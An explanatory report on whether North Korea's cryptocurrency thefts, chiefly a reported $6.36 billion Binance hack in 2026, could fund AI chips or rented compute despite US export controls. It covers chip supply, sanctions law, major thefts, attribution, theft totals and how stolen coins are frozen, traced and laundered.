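# Could stolen cryptocurrency let sanctioned states buy AI compute despite export controls?

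## What are compute controls, and what would it take to buy a way around them?

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Compute controls restrict who may buy the specialised chips that provide it, or use those chips remotely. The United States began introducing these controls in October 2022, chiefly to slow China's progress in AI and its military uses, and negotiated matching rules on chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The controls also cover North Korea, Iran and Russia, which all face broad economic sanctions.

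North Korea steals cryptocurrency, which gives it money that sanctions do not easily reach. The FBI holds its hackers responsible for taking more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. That sum would buy a lot of chips on an open market, but the market is not open to North Korea, so the money matters only if it can pay a supplier who does not know or does not care who the customer is.

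### AI accelerators and the firms that make them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training or running it mostly involves multiplying and adding numbers. AI accelerators are chips that do many thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. The best-known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, originally designed to draw images in video games). Analysts use one of these, the H100, as a standard for comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, converts other chips into "H100 equivalents" by comparing their top speeds, but warns that the conversion does not perfectly reflect how chips perform on real work.

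Training a large model takes so much arithmetic that whether it is practical depends on the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of its rated speed for this kind of work, it would need about 40,000 years to do that training, while 100,000 of them working together would need a little under five months.

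Getting the chips to work together is hard because they must exchange results throughout the run, and slow connections leave them idle. Nvidia first responded to the US controls in 2022 by making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips, which put them just under the legal threshold. The US government closed that gap the following year, though the Chinese company DeepSeek had by then obtained H800s and used them for its language model, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

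Running a finished model (inference) takes much less compute than training one, at least for a small number of users. The model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, each with 288 gigabytes, has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each and plenty of working space. But compute needs grow with use. OpenAI serves around a billion people, which took roughly half of its compute in 2025.

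Few companies can make AI accelerators, which need three scarce inputs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the suppliers of each. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic, which does the computing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins the logic and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. The paper argues that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor every new chip and, in the worst case, to halt production.

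Many steps in the chip supply chain have a single firm, whereas each dual-use good overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper puts the cost of building the chip supply chain at trillions of dollars, spent over decades, so no plausible theft would pay for a rival one. A barred buyer has to obtain finished chips made in the same factories everyone else uses. Supply is also tight, with all three memory makers effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

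Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than their production. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts the world total at around 20 million H100 equivalents, so everyone else, including Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms and governments, owned nearly 6 million. A hidden buyer is more likely to get compute from one of these other owners than from Amazon or TSMC.

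### Sanctions and export controls

Two bodies of law stand between a sanctioned state and those chips. People often run them together, but they block different things.

Financial sanctions, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers in the United States, restrict whom people may pay or deal with. Export controls restrict what they may ship, to which country, to which customer and for what use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of them. An American bank that knowingly handles a payment for a North Korean front company breaks sanctions even if the company is buying office furniture. A trader who sends H100s to a laboratory in Shanghai without a licence breaks export controls even if the laboratory is on no sanctions list and the money was obtained legally.

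Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. These include advanced AI chips from Taiwan, wherever they are going. BIS guidance of May 2026 also confirmed that an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a company anywhere if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The list includes North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. Since November 2026, a further rule has covered data centres that rent large amounts of compute to such companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

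The controls vary in strictness by country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *North Korea export controls*, an exporter needs a licence to send North Korea even spare parts for a medical device. For Iran, an exporter who ships without a required Treasury authorisation also violates the export rules, according to the Bureau's *Iran export controls*. The embargo on Iran appears in eCFR's *§ 746.7 Iran*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. The think tank CNAS (2022) described the controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine as covering whole classes of technology, including computers and electronics, with a policy of refusing licences. The Bureau soon widened those controls.

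Washington has bargained with China over AI chips. In August 2025 it approved sales of two reduced-performance chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it reopened a licensed route for selling the more powerful H200, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

| State | US financial sanctions | US export controls on AI accelerators | Source for the export rule |
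|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Nearly all dealings barred; UN sanctions apply too | Licence needed, as for everything except ordinary food and medicine | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Iran | Comprehensive trade and investment embargo | Licence needed; refusal is the norm | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Russia | Many banks, companies and officials blocked, but no full embargo | Licence needed for every item on the control list since April 2022 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
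| China | Aimed at particular companies and people | Licence needed for advanced chips; some sales approved | Congressional Research Service |

Stolen cryptocurrency therefore matters most to North Korea, which is short of both money and legal ways to pay. A Chinese technology company has plenty of money and can usually spend it through ordinary banks, so stolen cryptocurrency would do little to help it get restricted chips.

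Even for North Korea, cryptocurrency gets around only some of the obstacles. It lets the state hold and move value without a bank, but it does not make a shipment legal or conceal who ends up with the goods. Concealment is possible because of a weakness in the export controls themselves. They work only if someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a shipment is diverted through a third country, and stop barred customers from renting equivalent compute or pooling weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls do not provide any of these abilities. Sellers' liability also often depends on what they knew about the end use, so a customer with a good cover story can defeat the rule without the seller breaking it on purpose.

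### How stolen cryptocurrency moves

A cryptocurrency exists as entries in a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret keys to a set of entries, and anyone who copies the keys can move the funds. Most people leave the keys with an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrencies for one another or for bank money and commonly holds customers' funds. Exchanges are attractive targets because one break-in can expose the funds of many customers.

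The major cryptocurrency ledgers are public and permanent, so investigators can use blockchain tracing to follow stolen coins from address to address. They can also identify who is behind an address when it transacts with a business that verifies its customers' identities. After the Binance theft, the FBI published a list of addresses it tied to the hackers and urged exchanges and other firms to block transactions with them.

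Several services make tracing harder, though most also have legitimate uses. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, typically by locking coins on the first and issuing matching ones on the second, so an investigator has to continue tracing on a different ledger. A mixer pools coins from many users and pays them out again, which obscures the link between sender and receiver. A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. Holders avoid the price swings of other cryptocurrencies, but the issuer can often freeze their tokens.

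The launderer still needs money that a server manufacturer would accept, and often gets it through an over-the-counter broker, a dealer who swaps cryptocurrency for cash or bank money outside an exchange. *From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower*, an article on the North Korea analysis website 38 North, notes that US sanctions have increasingly singled out Chinese and Russian brokers and shell companies that launder North Korea's takings. The article describes those takings as a national treasury "that sanctions cannot touch". That may be true of coins in a wallet, but it is much less true of a purchase of AI chips, because sanctions can target every broker, bank and supplier involved.

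### From theft to a working model

To buy compute with stolen cryptocurrency, a state must steal the coins, launder them, and then find someone willing to sell it accelerators, or a cloud company or data centre that rents them by the hour or month. If it buys the chips, it has to take delivery, very likely through a front company in a third country, whereas if it rents them it only has to log in. The chips then need electricity, cooling and engineers, and someone has to put them to good use.

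A state that rents chips has less to obtain itself, because the provider supplies the building, the power and much of the expertise. But it gives up control, since a provider that becomes suspicious can cut off access the same day, whereas chips the state holds itself would keep working.

Every step has to succeed, which favours the defenders. As a hypothetical illustration, if there were six steps and each worked 80% of the time, all six would work only about 26% of the time. But that is the chance for a single attempt, and a state that loses the price of a seized shipment can try again. After a large theft, it can afford more failed attempts as well as more chips. Trying again helps less when the obstacle is permanent, such as a shortage of electricity at home.

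### What the compute would be for

How much compute a state needs, and therefore how hard it is to get around the controls, depends on what the state wants to do with it. Three aims should be considered separately.

The most modest aim is to run models that already exist. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and export controls on chips can't withdraw an "open-weight" model once it is out. A large one fits on a single server of the kind described above. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each, so eight of them draw about as much power as a few electric ovens. Smaller models run on ordinary gaming cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. This aim also gets easier with time, because the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a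 year, depending on the task, according to Epoch AI.

A state might instead want to train specialised models, for example to find flaws in software, imitate voices or pick out targets in drone footage. Adapting an open-weight model to a narrow task can take one server and a good dataset, while building a capable model from scratch can take thousands of chips for months. Training specialised models is the hardest of the three aims to judge from outside, because the compute needed depends heavily on how much of other people's published work the state can use.

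The third aim is to compete with the best models at the frontier, which takes far more compute than the first two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading American developers. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100 equivalents at SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, to 1.74 million at OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly eight times the value of the whole Binance haul before laundering.

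According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, even if a state managed to match the largest one in secret, it would have only a quarter of the leader's capacity fourteen months later, and would have to build in secret again, on a larger scale, to catch up.

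## How much have North Korean hackers stolen?

North Korean hackers robbed banks before they robbed cryptocurrency exchanges. In February 2016 they broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its credentials to send 35 payment orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its dollars. The New York bank carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. An intermediary bank questioned a misspelt name on a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka, and Bangladesh got that money back. The other $81 million reached accounts in Manila, and most of it disappeared into casinos. In 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with taking part.

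The thieves ended up with less than a tenth of what they tried to take, partly because of bad luck. Reuters later reported that staff in New York held back the remaining orders partly because the Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and a shipping company on a US sanctions list was also called Jupiter. But the episode also exposed a basic problem with robbing banks, which is that an international payment passes through several institutions and any of them can hold it up to ask questions.

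A cryptocurrency transfer skips those institutions. It goes through at any hour, usually within minutes, and nobody can reverse it. By 2017 exchanges held large sums, and many were young companies with little security. North Korea also had a new reason to look for money, because UN sanctions in 2016 and 2017 cut off most of its legal exports, including coal, seafood and textiles. In 2022 the FBI, CISA and the US Treasury warned in a joint advisory, *TraderTraitor*, that a North Korean state-sponsored group had been targeting blockchain companies since at least 2020.

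### The main cryptocurrency thefts before Binance

In March 2022 hackers took about $600 million from Ronin, the bridge used by players of the online game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed approval from five of the nine computers that ran the bridge. The hackers gained control of five after a fake job offer led an engineer at Sky Mavis, the game's maker, to open an infected file. Nobody noticed for six days. The FBI blamed North Korea the following month. It has since tied the same hackers to smaller thefts, according to The Record, including $100 million from Harmony's Horizon bridge and, in 2023, $100 million from Atomic Wallet, $60 million from Alphapo and $37 million from CoinsPaid.

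The Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, then worth $308 million, in May 2024. Two months earlier, one of the attackers had posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and persuaded an employee of Ginco, a DMM supplier that made wallet software, to run malicious code disguised as a pre-employment test, according to *FBI blames North Korea for $308 million crypto hack* (Candid.Technology). The group later used that employee's access to tamper with a genuine DMM transaction. In December, the FBI, a US Defense Department cyber crime centre and Japan's National Police Agency jointly blamed the North Korean group they call TraderTraitor. DMM Bitcoin shut down the same month, The Hacker News (2024) reported.

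Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, lost $1.5 billion in ether in February 2025, again through a supplier. The hackers compromised a developer's computer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers from its main store of coins. They then changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the theft within a week.

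North Korean groups stole $643 million in cryptocurrency in the first half of 2026, two thirds of the worldwide total, according to figures from the tracing company TRM Labs reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Most of that came from two attacks in April on decentralised finance services, which run on blockchain code with no central operator holding customers' accounts. One attack took $285 million from Drift. The other took nearly $300 million from KelpDAO, and the FBI attributed it to the North Korean group TraderTraitor, as Greig reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). In September the exchange Bitget lost more than $387 million and blamed North Korean hackers.

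Several of these thefts began when someone deceived an employee, often with a job offer. The FBI warned in *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024) that even people well versed in cybersecurity could be fooled, because the hackers tailor their approaches so closely to the target.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That is more than four times the Bybit theft, previously the largest on record. The hackers took the coins from wallets on ten blockchains and moved most of the coins out in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

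So much money could leave so fast because exchanges keep a stock of coins in "hot" wallets to pay withdrawals quickly. These wallets are connected to the internet and can pay out without a person approving each transfer. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, noted that the wallet at the centre of the theft had processed more than 31 million transactions. The attackers wrote transactions that Binance's own systems signed, without removing the wallet's keys. According to Donnelly, Bitget lost its money the same way five weeks earlier. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that the attacker may have "hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money".

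Binance published its own account of the break-in five days later, describing a campaign that began in June (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). An engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance's security team caught it and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned useful details about the engineer and others on the developer team.

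In September a different approach worked. Someone contacted a software engineer about a job, and at the second interview told the engineer to download an assignment containing malicious code, which Binance's security software missed. The hackers could now reach Binance's systems and swap legitimate tools for malicious ones, and they removed traces of the break-in. By 20 October they had begun using the engineer's computer to take over two more computers. Nine days later they reached the wallet tools.

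The first transactions took almost $400 million and set off an alert. Binance began to investigate, but then $1.4 billion in bitcoin left the platform, and the hackers carried out about 50 more transactions by other means. Binance acknowledged that it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke the hackers' access during the attack. Binance puts the total at $6.34 billion, slightly below TRM Labs' figure. Other companies helped it freeze part of the money.

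Binance closed for several days and replaced the stolen coins from its reserves, so the loss fell mainly on the company. It also disclosed that it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts to break in during 2026. An attacker can fail dozens of times at one company and still steal billions of dollars with one success. The size of the theft depended on the victim, though, because hackers can take only what an exchange keeps within reach of its automated systems, and few exchanges handle nearly as much volume as Binance.

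### How investigators decide that North Korea did it

Part of the evidence comes from the blockchain. Thieves sometimes send newly stolen coins through addresses they used before, or mix the proceeds of two thefts. After the Bybit theft, an independent investigator known as ZachXBT showed that some of the coins had been mixed with coins stolen from another exchange, Phemex, a month earlier. Investigators also compare malware, rented servers and fake recruiter profiles. TRM Labs used both blockchain and other evidence to attribute the Binance theft to North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto theft* (2026).

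Security companies also track TraderTraitor as Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces, while the 2022 US advisory used the broader labels Lazarus Group and APT38. Each company groups break-ins by the evidence it has, so the labels overlap but don't match exactly.

Outsiders can check only some of this. The FBI's list of addresses from the Binance theft includes hundreds of wallets (Reddy, 2026, *FBI confirms North Korea behind record $6.36B Binance crypto heist*), but governments rarely release the intelligence behind an attribution. A hacked company may also prefer to blame a skilled foreign state because that is less embarrassing than losing to ordinary criminals. Tracing the coins may not settle the question either. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers almost at once, so people tracking the coins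 are watching the launderers. If those launderers have other clients, the way they move coins is weak evidence of who stole them.

North Korea denies the Binance theft. Kim Yo Jong, sister of the country's leader, called the accusation "absurd". On the day of the FBI's announcement, President Trump told Fox Business that "we don't know if it's North Korea". But the FBI, the Secret Service, TRM Labs and Binance itself all concluded that North Korea was responsible, and the fake job interview fits a pattern going back years. There is little serious doubt that they are right. Attributions of smaller thefts are less certain, because they may rest on one company's judgment.

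### Annual totals

The two most cited counts come from the tracing companies TRM Labs and Chainalysis. The table shows Chainalysis's figures for full years and TRM Labs' figure for 2026 through 30 October. Beside each year's total is the largest theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea.

| Year | Estimated total | Source of total | Largest theft attributed by the FBI | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
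| 2022 | $1.7 billion | Chainalysis | Ronin, about $600 million | 35% |
| 2023 | $0.66 billion | Chainalysis | Atomic Wallet, $100 million | 15% |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million | 23% |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis | Bybit, $1.5 billion | 74% |
| 2026 (to 30 October) | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs | Binance, $6.36 billion | 86% |

Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers had stolen $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, which leaves about $1 billion for the years before 2022. TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion since 2017. Subtracting its $7.4 billion for 2026 leaves about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, so Chainalysis's total for roughly the same period is a quarter higher.

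Some of that gap comes from attribution. Chainalysis first estimated that North Korea stole just over $1 billion in 2023, then cut the figure by about a third after deciding that other thieves were probably behind some of the large hacks. Governments tend to be more cautious about publicly blaming North Korea. In January 2025 the United States, Japan and South Korea attributed five thefts to it, worth just under half of what Chainalysis counted for 2024. One of the five, from the South Korean exchange Upbit, took place in 2019.

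The Upbit theft also shows how much the estimated value of a theft depends on which day's price is used. The hackers took 342,000 ether, worth about $50 million at the time. When South Korean police blamed North Korea five years later, the same coins would have fetched about $1 billion. Most counts use the price on the day of the theft, but even a few days can make a difference. The tracing company Elliptic put the value of the Ronin theft on the day it happened at $540 million. Other estimates, made when Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, came to more than $600 million. North Korea's actual proceeds differ from both figures because they depend on when it sold the coins.

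The counts also treat small thefts differently. TRM Labs includes 100 incidents in almost ten years, while Chainalysis counted 47 in 2024 alone, according to Particle News' *North Korean hackers linked to 308m theft from Japanese crypto exchange*. Dozens of thefts of a few million dollars each add up to a noticeable sum, but not enough to change the overall picture.

A third count comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states that took over reporting on UN sanctions against North Korea after Russia blocked the UN's own panel of experts in 2024. In October 2025 the team put the thefts at $2.8 billion between January 2024 and September 2025. The US State Department later added $400 million for the following three months, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The total is $3.2 billion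 over about two years, close to Chainalysis's $3.36 billion for 2024 and 2025. However, the team draws on information from private companies as well as its member governments, so the two counts are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

Estimates of the older thefts differ by a billion dollars or so, but this matters little for the question of compute because North Korea has probably spent much of that money already. All the counts show that the sums became much larger in 2025 and 2026, mostly because of two thefts.

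### Relying on a few large thefts

TRM Labs attributes $12.8 billion in thefts to North Korean hackers, including $9.1 billion from five thefts at Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin. The Binance theft alone makes up half the total. The other 95 incidents brought in about $3.7 billion, or roughly $39 million each, and averaged somewhat less than $400 million a year over the whole period.

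Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, cited Chainalysis figures showing that the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from about $51 million in 2021 to about $186 million in 2026. If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is close to TRM Labs' $7.4 billion, that average implies about 40 attacks. Excluding the Binance theft, the other 39 would have taken only about $27 million each. On those figures, the typical attack has become smaller since 2021, and the average rose because of the Binance theft.

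Income from hacking would be hard to rely on for a state that wanted to buy compute over several years. A data centre has continuing bills for electricity, repairs and staff, and its chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. A government with a regular budget can promise a supplier quarterly payments, but North Korea cannot know whether its hackers will bring in $660 million next year, as they may have done in 2023, or several billion. It also cannot choose when the money will arrive. The Binance hackers worked for months before they reached the wallets, and an alert engineer could have stopped them at any point.

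A state would sensibly spend the proceeds of a large theft on things it can buy outright, such as servers. Smaller, more regular income would suit renting, because the state could rent less when money is short. It could also save a windfall and spend it gradually, but it would then have to protect the money from seizure and from falls in the price of cryptocurrency.

Another theft on the scale of the Binance hack is possible but hard to count on. Exchanges will now look for the weaknesses that the hackers used, and Binance has already rebuilt the affected systems. But according to Lee, North Korea selects students with a talent for mathematics and science and gives them three to five years of specialised training in cyberwarfare. Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Lee that the Binance hack would "certainly not be the last". That seems right about theft in general, but only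 two recorded thefts exceed $1 billion, both from the past two years, and that is too few to estimate how often such large thefts will succeed.

### The steadier income from IT workers

North Korea also earns money from people who hold ordinary technology jobs under false names. They steal or buy identities, apply for well-paid remote jobs, mostly at foreign companies, and send much of their pay to the state. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes teams of them living illegally in China and elsewhere. The UN's panel of experts estimated in 2024 that the scheme brought in $250 million to $600 million a year.

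At that rate, the workers would need 10 to 25 years to earn as much as the hackers took from Binance. But the money arrives as salaries, so the state can plan around it. It also comes from many employers, and losing any one worker reduces the total only slightly.

*Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* named ten people and one entity sanctioned on 28 October 2026, the day before the Binance theft. The Treasury accuses two of them, both Russians, of handling about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean shell company, according to Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*. These sums, handled by individual middlemen, are tiny next to a large exchange theft, but millions of dollars are enough to rent a useful amount of compute for a while.

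The workers and the hackers belong to the same state apparatus. According to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), the monitoring team tied both to UN-sanctioned organisations and identified front companies through which the workers' earnings flow. A state that already runs front companies to collect wages has some of the people and paperwork it would need to order servers.

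The workers are part of a larger programme of labour abroad. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) describes North Koreans working in Africa, Russia, China and other parts of Asia. MSMT sent 35 countries advance notice of its findings.

### The thefts compared with North Korea's economy

Lee reported that the sum taken from Binance equals 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product in 2025, which implies an economy of about $29 billion. Any such figure is an outside estimate, because North Korea does not publish its national accounts. GDP measures what a country produces, so it excludes stolen money. The comparison mainly shows how much one theft could mean to a country that size.

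Foreign currency is a better measure of North Korea's ability to import chips, since it cannot pay for them with its own money. South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, put North Korea's recorded exports in 2024 at about $360 million. The Binance theft was worth more than 17 years of exports at that level.

Recorded trade leaves out arms sales, however, which have grown greatly. Lee cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, far more than all the cryptocurrency thefts in TRM Labs' count combined. Russia has paid partly in oil and military equipment, which a chip dealer would not accept. But because of the war, North Korea depends less on theft than it did a few years ago and can more easily set aside some of the stolen money for a new purpose.

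North Korea would have to weigh spending on compute against older priorities. US officials have long said that the thefts pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and Lee reports that the Binance money could also help modernise North Korea's conventional forces.

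## How much of the stolen money can be spent?

By late November 2026 there was no public evidence that North Korea had turned any of the Binance money into cash. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters report, described the launderers as moving closer to cashing out but still needing to go through brokers. Stablecoin issuers and others had frozen a little under half of the haul. The thieves controlled the rest, worth roughly $2 billion to $3 billion depending on the day's prices. A reasonable guess is that North Korea will eventually be able to spend about $1.6 billion of it, though the figure could be as low as $0.7 billion or as high as $2.8 billion.

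### Getting into coins that nobody can freeze

A thief who takes stablecoins has to get rid of them before the issuer freezes them, while bitcoin and ether have no issuer to freeze them. The Binance hackers took both kinds of asset, and Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) uses TRM Labs' data to trace the response. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze 971 million tokens 37 minutes after the main transfers. Circle, which issues USDC, froze 823 million three minutes later. Two smaller issuers took about an hour longer. Shortly after midnight, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a committee with emergency powers over a network that runs on top of Ethereum, forced about $30 million out of the attackers' wallet.

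The hackers sold what they could before the freezes took effect. They swapped about 325 million USDT for 122,300 ether, paying roughly $2,650 a coin when the market price was $2,300 to $2,350, and so lost about 12% of the value. They also deposited 60 million USDT with the lending service Aave and borrowed ether worth about $46 million against it. They will presumably never repay the loan, so they in effect sold those tokens at a discount of nearly a quarter. The data company Bitquery estimated their total loss from bad prices at about $119 million, most of which went to traders, trading bots and the operators who assemble blocks of transactions.

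The Bybit thieves did not have this problem in 2025, because almost everything they took was ether. Weeks after that theft, investigators had frozen about $43 million, or 3% of the stolen money, compared with 42% within hours in the Binance case. Novaknown attributes the difference to which assets were stolen, not to a better response. That is mostly right, but speed also mattered. If Tether had waited until the next morning, the hackers could have kept selling USDT overnight, and even at a 12% loss they would have kept most of its value.

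### Breaking the trail

Coins that can't be frozen can still be traced. Exchanges that check their customers will refuse or hold coins from the addresses on the FBI's list, so launderers try to hide the coins' connection to those addresses before offering them to anyone.

The thieves started slowly. Nine days after the theft, Elliptic found that they had not moved the stolen bitcoin or the main store of ether, but had converted about $175 million in other assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Then, over two days in the third week of November, wallets tied to the hack moved $594 million in ether. *Binance Hacker Moves $594 Million in Stolen Ether in Two Days* (Faisal, 2026) notes that only part of that went through services that swap coins between blockchains. The rest went from one of the thieves'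 wallets to another, which makes more work for investigators but does not launder the money by itself.

The main swap service was THORChain, a network of computers that exchanges coins on one blockchain for coins on another without checking users' identities. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimate that more than $600 million of the Binance money had passed through it by 27 November, though Elliptic warned that some of it may have gone through more than once. The launderers have also used coinjoins, which mix many people's bitcoin in a single transaction. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reported Elliptic's count as of 20 November, about 90% of which had been mixed in the previous four days. A week later, the count was $342 million. The coinjoin count probably overlaps with the THORChain total, because the launderers can swap ether for bitcoin and then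 mix the bitcoin.

The launderers pay little in fees. TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned at most $1 million from their swaps, less than 0.2% of the $600 million.

The thieves lost nearly $500 million in three weeks by holding the stolen coins, about four times what they lost on bad trades during the theft. TRM Labs valued their 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin at about $2.4 billion on 30 October, which implies a bitcoin price of around $78,000. The valuations that Faisal and CoinLab reported three weeks later imply prices of about $64,500 for bitcoin and $1,750 for ether, which made the same coins worth $1.9 billion. CoinLab has since listed bitcoin at about $58,400 and ether at about $1,600, which would reduce their value to $1.7 billion.

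Prices can also rise, and North Korea has sometimes waited years to launder what it stole. 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* cites a tracing company's finding that in 2022 the country still held $170 million in unlaundered cryptocurrency, some of it from thefts in 2017. But waiting also gives investigators time to re-examine old transactions with better tools or newly identified addresses. The coins stolen from Harmony in 2022 did not move for months. When they did, Elliptic spotted them on their way to Binance and Huobi, which froze some of them, according to The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack*.

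The Bybit thieves were much quicker, swapping most of their ether for bitcoin within about two weeks, much of it through THORChain. According to Novaknown, investigators later lost track of more than $1 billion of the Bybit money, over two thirds of the total. Tracing alone therefore did not stop most of the money, though this doesn't prove that North Korea received $1 billion.

### Brokers and criminal networks

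Eventually someone has to buy the coins with ordinary money. According to 38 North, brokers in China and Southeast Asia now typically buy the stolen coins at a discount and pay mainly in yuan. Some use mirror payments, in which the broker receives value in one place and an associate pays out the same amount somewhere else, so no money crosses a border. Others settle in goods or cash. The payments go to North Korean front companies or directly to North Korea's suppliers.

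The best-documented laundering network centred on Sim Hyon Sop, a North Korean bank representative who worked in Dubai and then in the Chinese border city of Dandong. US prosecutors charged Sim in April 2023 with conspiring with three traders, including one in China's Shandong province and one in Hong Kong. The traders turned stolen cryptocurrency into US dollars, which they used to pay Hong Kong front companies for goods that North Korea wanted. This is the most important laundering case for this question because the money went all the way from a hacked exchange to a purchase.

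In Cambodia, much of the business ran through Huione Group, a payments, insurance and property conglomerate. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, found in 2025 that Huione had received at least $37.6 million from North Korean thefts. A North Korean with close ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, worked with Huione's payments subsidiary from 2022 to 2024. After the Harmony theft, the thieves sent $21.9 million to an exchange based in Russia, and more to a Russian in Argentina who ran a network of money changers. Argentine police seized $15 million in cash from the Russian, but only about $121,000 in cryptocurrency.

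Money is much harder to follow once it has left the blockchain. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) notes that the proceeds can now pass through organised crime, human couriers and cash systems, where investigators have to use traditional methods. White's *It’s always North Korea* (2026) adds a few more outlets, including exchanges that barely check identities, people who lend their names to pass a bank's checks, and criminal escrow services, which hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers.

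Brokers charge a lot because they risk arrest, sanctions and seizure. Using them also exposes North Korea to informers and undercover police, which a swap service does not. The amounts in the published cases are small, and even $1.6 billion would be more than forty times what FinCEN traced to Huione. Those cases cover only what investigators found, and the Bybit money suggests that the real capacity is much larger, but the Binance coins would still be very hard for any one network to handle.

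### Where the Binance money is

TRM Labs initially counted $2.7 billion of the $6.36 billion as frozen and $2.4 billion as bitcoin and ether, which leaves about $1.26 billion. Novaknown's account explains most of the remainder.

| What happened to it | Approximate value at the time of the theft |
|---|---|
| Frozen during the first night | $2.7 billion |
| Held as bitcoin and ether | $2.4 billion |
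| USDT deposited in JustLend, a lending service | $300 million |
| Held as XRP, a coin with no freeze function | $296 million |
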